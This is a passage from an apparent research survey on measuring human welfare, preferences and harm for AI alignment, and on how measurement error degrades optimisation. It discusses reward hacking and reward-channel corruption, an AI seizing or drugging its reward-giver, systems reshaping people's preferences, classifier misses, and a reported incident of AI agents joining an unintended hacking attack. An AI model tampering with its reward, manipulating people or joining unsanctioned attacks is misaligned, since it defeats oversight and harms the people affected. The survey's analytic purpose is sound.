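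The common scale that Ann's and Bob's preferences couldn't supply also tends to go unstated. If a judge lets Mr. Benjamin smoke at a window near the woman with asthma, the verdict implies a relative weighting of his craving and her breathing, although nobody wrote it down. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a designer may need to make trade-offs between values, such as dignity and truth, as well as between people. A single verdict can involve both kinds of trade-off, and nobody reading it could tell how they were made.

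A proposal that leaves the measurement to others should specify the accuracy it needs, such as scores correct to within half a point or no more than one wrong verdict in a hundred. Proposals rarely do this, and even Buhl and colleagues' safety case gives no figure for the judges' systematic error.

Besides tampering with the reading, a system can change the thing it is supposed to measure. In what Großmann calls *performative target shift*, the system changes people's preferences or values themselves. Suppose a hospital's assistant chats with long-stay patients every day, and after three months they mind much less about being woken at night. They answer a survey sincerely and it measures their attitude correctly, but the results can't show whether the assistant has served these patients or worn them down.

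Influence can even make correct records misleading. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing, where software sends police to areas with more recorded crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10. If the police always go where the count is higher and record only what they see, they will go to the first district every day. After a year the record shows hundreds of offences there and still 10 in the other, though every entry is true. A hospital agent that sends its most observant nurses to the wards with the most recorded falls could produce the same result.

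People outside the system can influence it too. Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that if AI systems follow society's combined values, anyone who wants to control the systems has a reason to manipulate those values.

Finally, someone controls the decision. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows an economic framework for delegation, such as shareholders relying on a manager. An AI system can go wrong because its objective is a poor proxy, because the people relying on it can't see what it does, or because it serves some of those people at others' expense. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, a hospital's AI agent could have perfect measurements of patients' comfort and still work mainly for the insurer. LaCroix therefore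 asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs, and concludes that institutions have to keep managing these questions.

Settling who gets to make a decision can also reduce the need for measurement. Baum and Slavkovik recommend leaving some matters to individuals, an idea the economist Amartya Sen formalized in 1970. For example, someone who thinks nudity is wrong can have their own phone block it without a vote. Sen also proved that no rule can always guarantee such personal control along with certain other desirable properties, so this approach won't work everywhere. But if Mr. Benjamin makes the decision about nicotine patches, an estimate of his welfare is only advice, and an error in it does much less damage.

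### How much would a perfect oracle solve?

People have long disagreed about how much of the alignment problem would remain if someone settled how to measure welfare, preference or harm and built a program that returns the true value of any outcome.

The difficulty goes back to Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever its user specifies more likely to happen. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because each extra condition blocks one disaster and there are far too many to list.

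Matthew Barnett thinks that language models have weakened this argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he separates writing down a function that measures how good an outcome is from getting an AI to care about that function. An AI that merely understands human values wouldn't solve the first problem, since it could lie or keep quiet. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Developers could then use those models' answers as the function. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

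In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay was about the *algorithmic complexity* of human values, and never about whether an AI could understand or predict them. Algorithmic complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes something, and it matters here because a developer has to get an AI to want something that complicated. Barnett replied in the discussion below the essay that a working function would make this much easier, because the developer would only have to get the AI to pursue "whatever this function returns", which takes very few words to state.

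Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to get an AI to pursue anything in particular, so the approach would be too hard even with a perfect function. He added that a function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable AI may discover that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging a plan tends to be easier than making one, and developers can use simpler tools to help them supervise.

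One reader illustrated Yudkowsky's first reply with an example about cultured meat. Alice needs cow cells with about 500 particular genetic changes, and Bob gives her a formula that scores any genome. She now knows what to aim for, but she still can't make the changes.

Another reader noticed that if developers have no control over an AI's goals, the complexity of human values hardly matters. If the goals are random and the right ones take *N* bits (yes-or-no choices) to describe, the chance of getting them is about 1 in 2ᴺ. A perfect oracle for human values might reduce *N* from a billion to 100, but 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ is still about 1 in 10³⁰. If developers could fix 90 of those 100 bits, however, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,024, while fixing 90 bits out of a billion would still leave almost no chance. How much a perfect oracle helps therefore depends on how well developers can steer what a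 system pursues.

Both sides accept that an AI can know what people want without acting on it. Großmann gives a recent example from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that the attack was outside what anyone had intended, but joined in anyway. One of them wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Barnett could fairly say that the agent had read people's intentions correctly, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this didn't stop it from taking part.

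## How accurate are the real measures of welfare, preference and harm?

No measure of welfare, preference or harm is perfect, but researchers have tested many of the surveys, raters and harm classifiers that people use. Most of these tests measure reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), and far fewer measure validity (whether the instrument measures the right quantity). Researchers also report the results using different statistics. A correlation of 0.7 between two sets of answers isn't the same as 70% agreement, and 70% agreement is less impressive when there are only two possible answers.

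### Asking people how their lives are going

Researchers usually measure welfare by asking people about it. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) asked 3,938 American adults the same questions twice in 2012, on average 27 days apart, and correlated the two sets of answers. The correlation was 0.79 for the average of five questions about life satisfaction, and ranged from 0.67 to 0.74 for single questions about current life satisfaction. It was 0.57 for how happy people had felt the day before and 0.45 for how anxious they had felt. For separate questions about moods such as boredom, anger or joy, asked of groups of 415 to 477 people, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.59. Yes-or-no questions generally had lower correlations than questions with five or seven possible answers.

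If nobody's life really changed in those four weeks, a correlation of 0.74 means that 26% of the variance in the answers is noise. Suppose the answers run from 0 to 10 and have a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise then has a standard deviation of:

2 × √(1 − 0.74) ≈ 1.02

About a third of the answers would be more than a point too high or too low. In the average of a thousand people, this noise shrinks to about 0.03 points and hardly matters, but a one-point error is large for a doctor comparing two treatments for one patient.

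The lower figures for mood partly reflect real change. Someone who was cheerful at the first survey and miserable at the second may have answered correctly both times, but the change lowers the correlation just as a mistake would. Asking about a longer period should help, but may not help much. A German scale asks how often people felt angry, worried, happy or sad in the past four weeks. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* reports that its retest correlation was 0.54 after four to seven weeks, in a small sample.

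The OECD (2025) dropped three questions about yesterday's feelings from its recommended core survey for governments, partly because they need large samples to average out people's unusual days. An AI system looking after Mr. Benjamin has a sample of one person, although it could ask him every day.

To test whether survey answers are valid, researchers need something else to compare them with. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 survey records from Germany, Britain and Australia to check whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted who would move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the following year. Less satisfied people were more likely to do so, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events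 better than income, work, family, education and region combined.

That is impressive for a number people make up on the spot, but the satisfaction score sometimes predicted only slightly better than the other facts. For moving house in Germany, the model with the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. Across all 12 comparisons, the satisfaction models explained between 4% and 20%. They also included each person's age and usual tendency to leave, so the score alone explained less. Quitting a job is good evidence that somebody disliked it, but much weaker evidence about their welfare for anyone who thinks that health or autonomy counts whether or not people care about it.

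### What happens when the scale stretches

Researchers usually treat the steps on a happiness scale as equal. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that without strong assumptions of this kind, survey answers will almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose all ten people in group A say they are "pretty happy". In group B, four say "very happy", one says "pretty happy" and five say "not too happy". If "very happy" is scored 2, "pretty happy" 1 and "not too happy" 0, group A averages 1 and group B averages 0.9. But the answers give only an order, not the distances between them. If "very happy" is scored 2.5 instead, group B averages 1.1, which is higher than group A's average.

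A common alternative is to assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. The ranking is then safe if both curves have exactly the same variance, and otherwise some stretching of the scale reverses it. One way to stretch the top of the scale is to replace each happiness level *h* with e^(ch), where a larger *c* means more stretching. If group 1 has the higher mean (μ₁) and the smaller variance (σ₁²), the ranking flips once *c* is greater than:

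2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.2, this is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. At that value, happiness would be spread less unevenly than American incomes, so stretching the scale this much is not absurd. If the happier group has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to nine well-known findings and can reverse the usual result in each area. For example, Americans seem to have become slightly less happy between 1973 and 2006 as the country got richer, but their happiness also became more equal. If the bottom of the scale is stretched enough (a *c* of about 0.68 in that direction), average happiness rises with national income instead. The rise is statistically significant at the 5% level only when *c* is more than three times as large.

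Bond and Lang also tested the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way, and rejected it in every case they could test. They couldn't run the test on three-point questions, because the same answers could mean either that men are happier than women or that men have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

Other economists have replied by looking for evidence about the distances. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use the time people take to answer. A quick answer suggests that someone's feelings are well inside a category, so response times help to test assumptions about the shape of the curve.

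Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to measure how uneven the steps are, with 1,268 people in Britain. In one of their four methods, they told half the participants to treat the steps as equal. In two others, people rated their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and later gave the actual figures. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single jump, the methods gave values between 0.105 and 0.151. The results differed on which steps were wider, but none suggested that the scale was badly distorted.

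Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,513 estimates from 72 economics papers. Some amount of stretching could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but plausible stretching (up to 0.15 on the index) could reverse only 18%. It could reverse almost none of the papers' main results that were significant at the 5% level. The example with groups A and B reverses at about 0.11, which is within the plausible range, but a gap of 0.1 between two groups of ten people is far from statistically significant.

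Bond and Lang are right that the order of the answers alone establishes very little, but the direction of a strong result usually stays the same when the answer scale is stretched in plausible ways. The size of an effect is much less certain. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such stretching can change the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income tenfold, and a system that weighs one person's job against another's income needs that estimate.

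Their analysis also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, an assumption that Bond and Lang rejected. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, by the economist Daniel Benjamin with Cooper and colleagues, provides direct evidence against it. About 3,350 online workers answered calibration questions that should have the same answer for everybody. The workers used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were correlated with demographics. This systematic error looks exactly like a real difference in welfare between groups in a table of results.

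### Do raters agree, even with themselves?

Alignment research measures preferences mainly by asking people to compare two AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

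A rater who changes sides within three days has probably made a mistake or never cared much. Suppose raters have stable preferences and report them correctly with probability *p*. Two independent verdicts then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

This comes to 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. Even a perfect predictor of these raters' real preferences would match only 80% of their individual verdicts, so a reward model that scores 75% on such a test may predict the real preferences more than 75% of the time.

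Agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared AI answers to 300 prompts agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time (with an uncertainty range of 30% to 58%). They chose opposite winners in 10% of cases, and in the other disagreements one of them called it a tie. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other.

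Pooling many raters removes most of the random error. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences about where advertisements go in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and found that the overall preferences had a split-half reliability of about 0.97. But this test can't detect a mistake that most raters share, such as trusting a confident tone.

Some disagreement between people reflects different preferences rather than error. A patient who wants a short answer and a patient who wants every detail will choose different answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the preferences of particular users, and as of April 2026 the best model scored below 76% in every subject area. A hospital could distinguish differences in preference from error by giving the same people the same comparisons twice. If their choices match their own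 earlier choices much more often than they match other people's, most of the remaining disagreement probably reflects different preferences.

### Reward models and AI judges

Developers can't ask a person about every answer, so they train reward models or use AI judges. *DualEval* (2026) tested how often two reward models picked the answer that people had preferred, leaving out ties, so that guessing would score 50%:

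| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The public model did only slightly better than chance on coding. On maths, the proprietary model scored above the 80% ceiling calculated earlier, presumably because people are more consistent when an answer is clearly right or wrong.

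AI judges often agree with people at least as much as people agree with each other. In *TaP*, agreement between people and AI judges reached 90%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, it was 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65% for Claude Opus 4.8, well above the 44% between people. The AI judges agreed with each other even more, at over 90% in *TaP* and 82% in *Distill, Debate, Discover*. Their judgments may be less noisy than people's, or they may share biases, and we can't tell which from agreement alone.

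Some of the models' mistakes can't be explained by taste. When researchers swapped the order of two research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness stayed the same at least 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8's at least 80% of the time. On significance and clarity, Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts stayed the same only 72–76% of the time.

Averages can hide much of the disagreement between AI judges and people. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), people preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of 100 comparisons between two models, and three AI judges voting together preferred it in 66%. The judges disagreed with the people on 26 of the comparisons, but the totals were close because the disagreements mostly cancelled out.

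### What people click on and what they say they want

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from behaviour. If the two differ, at least one is a poor measure of what people want.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with users' stated preferences on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to respond to them, for instance by replying or lingering. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

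Twitter's experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the tweets it chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent tweets, and rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also considerably angrier. The gap for political tweets is fairly small, but it is systematic, so collecting more clicks wouldn't remove it.

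The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people don't normally rate some twenty tweets in a row when they read Twitter. It is also not clear that the survey answers are the better measure. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the resulting timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Some users may want this after careful thought, while others may just be reporting a different bias.

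### How often do people and classifiers spot harm?

People can agree well about harm when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether AI responses broke a particular rule about undesirable behaviour, with two people judging each of 90 cases. The two agreed on 88.9% of cases (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An AI judge agreed with the human raters on 86.7% of 180 comparisons (a kappa of 0.71). But the raters were given the rule, so the test didn't measure disagreement about which harms should count, the kind Mr. Benjamin's commentators had.

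Harm classifiers can wrongly flag safe content (false alarms) or let unsafe content through (misses), and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for these classifiers, scores the rates of both. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reported in July that Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier from 2024, missed 15% of violations in a curated set and 46% in a test set for AI agents, with false alarm rates of 9% and 10% respectively. Newer classifiers may well do better, but the rise in misses between the two tests still matters for a hospital, which would be using a classifier on cases the classifier's developers never saw.

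Even with the better pair of error rates, most blocked actions can be harmless when harm is rare. Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that misses 15% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 9% of harmless ones would block 85 harmful actions and 891 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes, and 15 harmful actions would still go ahead.

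Some of the measured error comes from the benchmark rather than the classifier. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable portion of its classifier's false alarms were on prompts that the benchmark labelled safe but that arguably should have been flagged, so the actual false-alarm rate should be lower than the measured one. This is plausible, though developers have an obvious reason to interpret disputed cases in their own favour. Checking only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree also misses those where both are wrong.

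All these harm figures concern whether content or behaviour fits a written category. A classifier could score perfectly on every one of these tests without being able to detect whether anyone ended up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### The errors side by side

The percentages below are rates of disagreement or error, so lower is better, while for correlations higher is better.

| Measure | Sample and date | Size of error | Main kind of error | Real differences mixed in |
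|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, one question (Kapteyn and colleagues) | 3,938 Americans, 2012 | Retest correlation 0.67–0.74 | Random | Some change over four weeks |
| Yesterday's happiness or anxiety (Kapteyn and colleagues) | The same people | Retest correlation 0.45–0.57 | Random | Good and bad days |
| Effects on life satisfaction (Kaiser and Lepinteur) | 72 papers, 2010–2025 | 18% can change direction under plausible stretching; trade-offs can change tenfold | Systematic | None |
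| Welfare compared between groups (Benjamin and colleagues) | About 3,350 online workers | Substantial, with no single figure | Systematic | None in the calibration questions |
| One rater, three days apart (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 10 people, 75 comparisons, 2026 | 32% | Random | A few changes of mind |
| Two raters, AI answers (*TaP*) | 300 prompts, 2025 | About 20% | Both | Taste |
| Two raters, research ideas (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | 2026 | 56%, mostly ties | Both | Judgement and taste |
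| Reward models (*DualEval*) | 120–376 comparisons per type of prompt, 2026 | 12.5–28.5% (proprietary), 29–43% (public) | Both | Taste, plus the raters' own mistakes |
| Three AI judges voting (*Beyond the Surface*) | 100 comparisons, 2025 | 26% | Both | Taste, plus the raters' own mistakes |
| Clicks as a measure of stated wishes (Milli and colleagues) | 806 Twitter users, 2023 | Political tweets rated 0.18 standard deviations lower | Systematic | Possibly wishes that people don't report |
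| People applying a rule about harm (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 90 cases, 2026 | 11% | Both | Different readings of the rule |
| A harm classifier (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | Two test sets, 2026 | 15–46% misses, 9–10% false alarms | Mostly systematic | Disputed labels |

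## What does measurement error do to a system that optimises?

A measurement error of a given size can be harmless in one design and ruinous in another, depending on how hard the system searches for high readings and whether its actions can change those readings.

### Estimate first, decide second

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson argued that getting the information can be separated from working out the right action. For one class of problems, control engineers have proved something very close to this. Suppose a machine controls Mr. Benjamin's blood pressure through a drip. His pressure is off target by x, the drip changes it by u, and the cost is the square of what remains, (x + u)². The machine can't observe x directly, but its sensors give it a best estimate, x̂. Then:

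expected cost = (x̂ + u)² + variance of the estimate's error

The drip can't affect the second term, so the machine should set u to −x̂, as it would if x̂ were the true value. The same rule holds with a worse sensor, although the loss is higher.

This property is called *certainty equivalence*. The related *separation principle* lets an engineer design the best estimator and the best controller separately and then combine them. Both hold for control over time if the dynamics are linear, the cost function is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve). The estimator is then a *Kalman filter*, which weighs each new reading against a prediction from the earlier ones. To set these weights, the filter must be given the noise level of the readings.

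A controller of this kind that observes the true state has a guaranteed safety margin, and stays stable even if its corrections are only a little over half as strong as planned. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain when the controller relies on a Kalman filter instead. His abstract reads, in full, "There are none." In one version of Doyle's counterexample, corrections 6% stronger than planned make the system unstable. So a design can handle noisy readings optimally and still fail because of a small mistake in its model of the patient.

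Alignment proposals also break most of the conditions:

- A quadratic cost treats a dose that is 2 units too high as four times as bad as one that is 1 unit too high. A real overdose can be fatal, which no later correction will fix.
- The theory assumes noise with a known distribution. Surveys and raters also have systematic errors, often of unknown size.
- The controller's actions don't affect how accurate its readings are. A chatbot's answers can affect how accurately people rate it.
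- One controller has all the information. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that when two controllers know different things, the best rules may not be linear even if the dynamics are linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian.

The drip also targets a particular pressure, so it does not favour high readings over low ones. Most of the designs in question search for the option with the highest reading, which creates an additional error.

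### The best-looking of a hundred plans

Suppose an AI agent drafts 100 care plans, and the hospital picks the one with the highest welfare reading. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each reading is the true value plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *s*. Although the errors average zero, the winning reading will be too high on average, because a plan is more likely to win if its error is large and positive.

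The size of the effect follows in three steps:

1. Given a reading *r*, the best guess of a plan's true value is r / (1 + s²). The fraction 1 / (1 + s²) is the share of the variance in readings that comes from real differences between plans.
2. The readings have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so the winning reading averages 2.51 × √(1 + s²).
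3. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true value, 2.51 / √(1 + s²).

| Number of plans | True value with no error | Reading, s = 1 | True value, s = 1 | Reading, s = 2 | True value, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

When *s* is 2, the winning reading is five times the true value. The true value still rises as the number of plans grows, so a longer search keeps helping, but by much less than the rise in the readings.

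*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and studied it in business decisions. In its simplest example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's figures because of a simulation error, but that pattern remained.

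One remedy is to shrink every estimate before comparing, as in step 1. This changes the forecast, but it can change which plan wins only if some readings are noisier than others. A reading of 3 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6, while a reading of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the second plan is the better choice. The Kalman filter in the drip does this shrinking automatically, which is why its controller can safely treat the estimate as true. A designer who doesn't know the size of the error can't shrink the readings correctly.

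Retest correlations give that size when the errors are purely random. If nobody's life changes between two surveys, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals 1 / (1 + s²), and the selection keeps a share of the possible gain equal to the square root of that correlation. Selecting on a single life-satisfaction question with a retest correlation of 0.74 would keep 86% of the gain, and selecting on a question about yesterday's anxiety, at 0.45, would keep 67%. Those losses are tolerable, but a retest can't detect errors that repeat, and the calculation also depends on the bell curve.

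### A few enormous errors

Now suppose that 99 readings in 100 are exactly right, and the hundredth comes from a fault. Faulty readings are enormous and vary widely in size, so whenever there is one, the plan with the largest faulty reading wins. That plan's expected true value is only the average for all plans, which is 0 here. With 10 plans there is a 90% chance of no faults, and the winner's expected true value is 1.39. With 100 plans the chance of no faults falls to 37% and the expected value to 0.92. With 1,000 plans there is almost certainly a fault, and the expected value is close to 0, about the same as if the hospital picked a plan at random.

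A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what heavy-tailed errors do to a common safeguard. When developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty based on *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed from the original chatbot's. They hope that a chatbot that stays close to the original will only give answers of a kind that the reward model scores accurately.

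Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard fails when errors are heavy-tailed. For any reward, however large, and any divergence, however small, some chatbot achieves both while being no more useful than the original. Suppose the original gives an answer with a faulty score of a million once in a million replies, and a new version does so once in a thousand replies but otherwise behaves as before. The new version's average score is about 1,000 higher, but its divergence from the original is only about 0.006. By comparison, choosing the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of 3.6.

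The outcome is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Weakening the penalty can then raise true value as far as one likes, provided true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extremely high scores and found none high enough for a system to exploit while incurring only a small penalty.

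That is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't show that the errors were independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they probably aren't. However, their theorem shows that bad chatbots with high scores exist, and it doesn't show that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit would also rule out this particular failure.

### What the score leaves out

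Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of optimising. Optimising a score that omits something people care about can make the result worse than the starting point, even if every measurement is exact.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people value several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

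With starting values chosen for illustration, and with no attribute able to fall below 0, the system could go through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 each | 6 each | 6 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does good, because the attributes its score leaves out can be reduced somewhat without much harm. Then it reduces them too far and starts to make things worse. The score rises throughout, so nobody who watches only the score will notice the change.

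Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This does serious damage under two further conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each extra unit of revenue matters less and is harder to gain. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If it can fall without limit, so can true utility. The proof assumes that the system optimises until it can improve no further, so the result doesn't apply to a hospital that switches its system off at the middle stage, but the hospital would have to watch the attributes it couldn't measure to know when to do that.

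Including every attribute may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising can still be catastrophic. It also gives a one-dimensional example in which the state people like least gets the highest score. The probabilities of different states vary erratically when optimisation is weak, but the worst state becomes almost certain when it is strong.

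*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information a safe objective needs. It compares a robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal, which is far more dangerous because it is competent enough that it may rearrange the world to achieve that goal. In a toy version of the paper's model, if 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the objective must contain at least 2,300 bits of information about what people want. If the chance of being attainable is one in a billion, it needs over two billion bits.

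The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is clearly false of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues analyse groups of outcomes with identical values and argue that the requirement would often stay enormous even then. But a realistic account of how preferences generalise is still missing. They also prove that with the right limit on the agent's capabilities, even a crude objective can do better than random behaviour.

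### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this subject in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold model. One optimisation method was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the answer the reward model scores highest is kept, as in the care plan example.

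The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula closely:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, α describes the initial gain and β the later damage. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at around 1,400 answers and be worse than without optimising beyond about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

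Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors true value always rises with measured value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model learns to reward length and keeps doing so well after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. In their tests, a penalty on divergence acted like stopping early and didn't improve the trade-off.

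*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

The most useful successor is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, because it links the gain to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, which also has bell-curve values, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to:

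√(smaller of K and log M)

Once the allowed divergence K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more optimisation is useless or harmful. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of comparisons raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The trend persisted in one set of runs where random noise reversed 33.6% of the comparisons. That rate is close to the 32% of choices that human raters changed after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so this amount of random inconsistency needn't ruin a reward model.

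None of these experiments includes the systematic errors that people make. The gold model was right by definition, and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between raters' labels and what people really want.

### When the system changes the reading

So far the errors have been there before the system starts looking. A system can also cause them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They describe this with a corruption function, C, which can differ from one situation to another:

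observed reward = C(situation, true reward)

In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

They prove that if C could be anything, no robot can do well. Suppose standing in the shower and baking a cake both give a reading of 1. In one possible world the shower is worthless and baking is worth 1 per step, and in another the reverse is true. The readings are identical, so the robot can't tell which world it is in. If it bakes for 100 steps, it might lose all of a possible 100. If it divides its time equally, it loses 50 in either world, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that observing behaviour isn't enough to distinguish a wish from its opposite. Both problems can be avoided by adding assumptions.

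Everitt and colleagues assume that readings are corrupt in only a limited number of situations. They rejected the more obvious assumption, which conditional designs usually make, that readings are always within some ε of the truth, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the reading is off by almost the whole scale. They report that even when few situations are corrupt, agents that try to correct for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible. One corrupt situation is enough if the robot can walk there and stay, and a test that averages errors over ordinary situations would hardly detect it.

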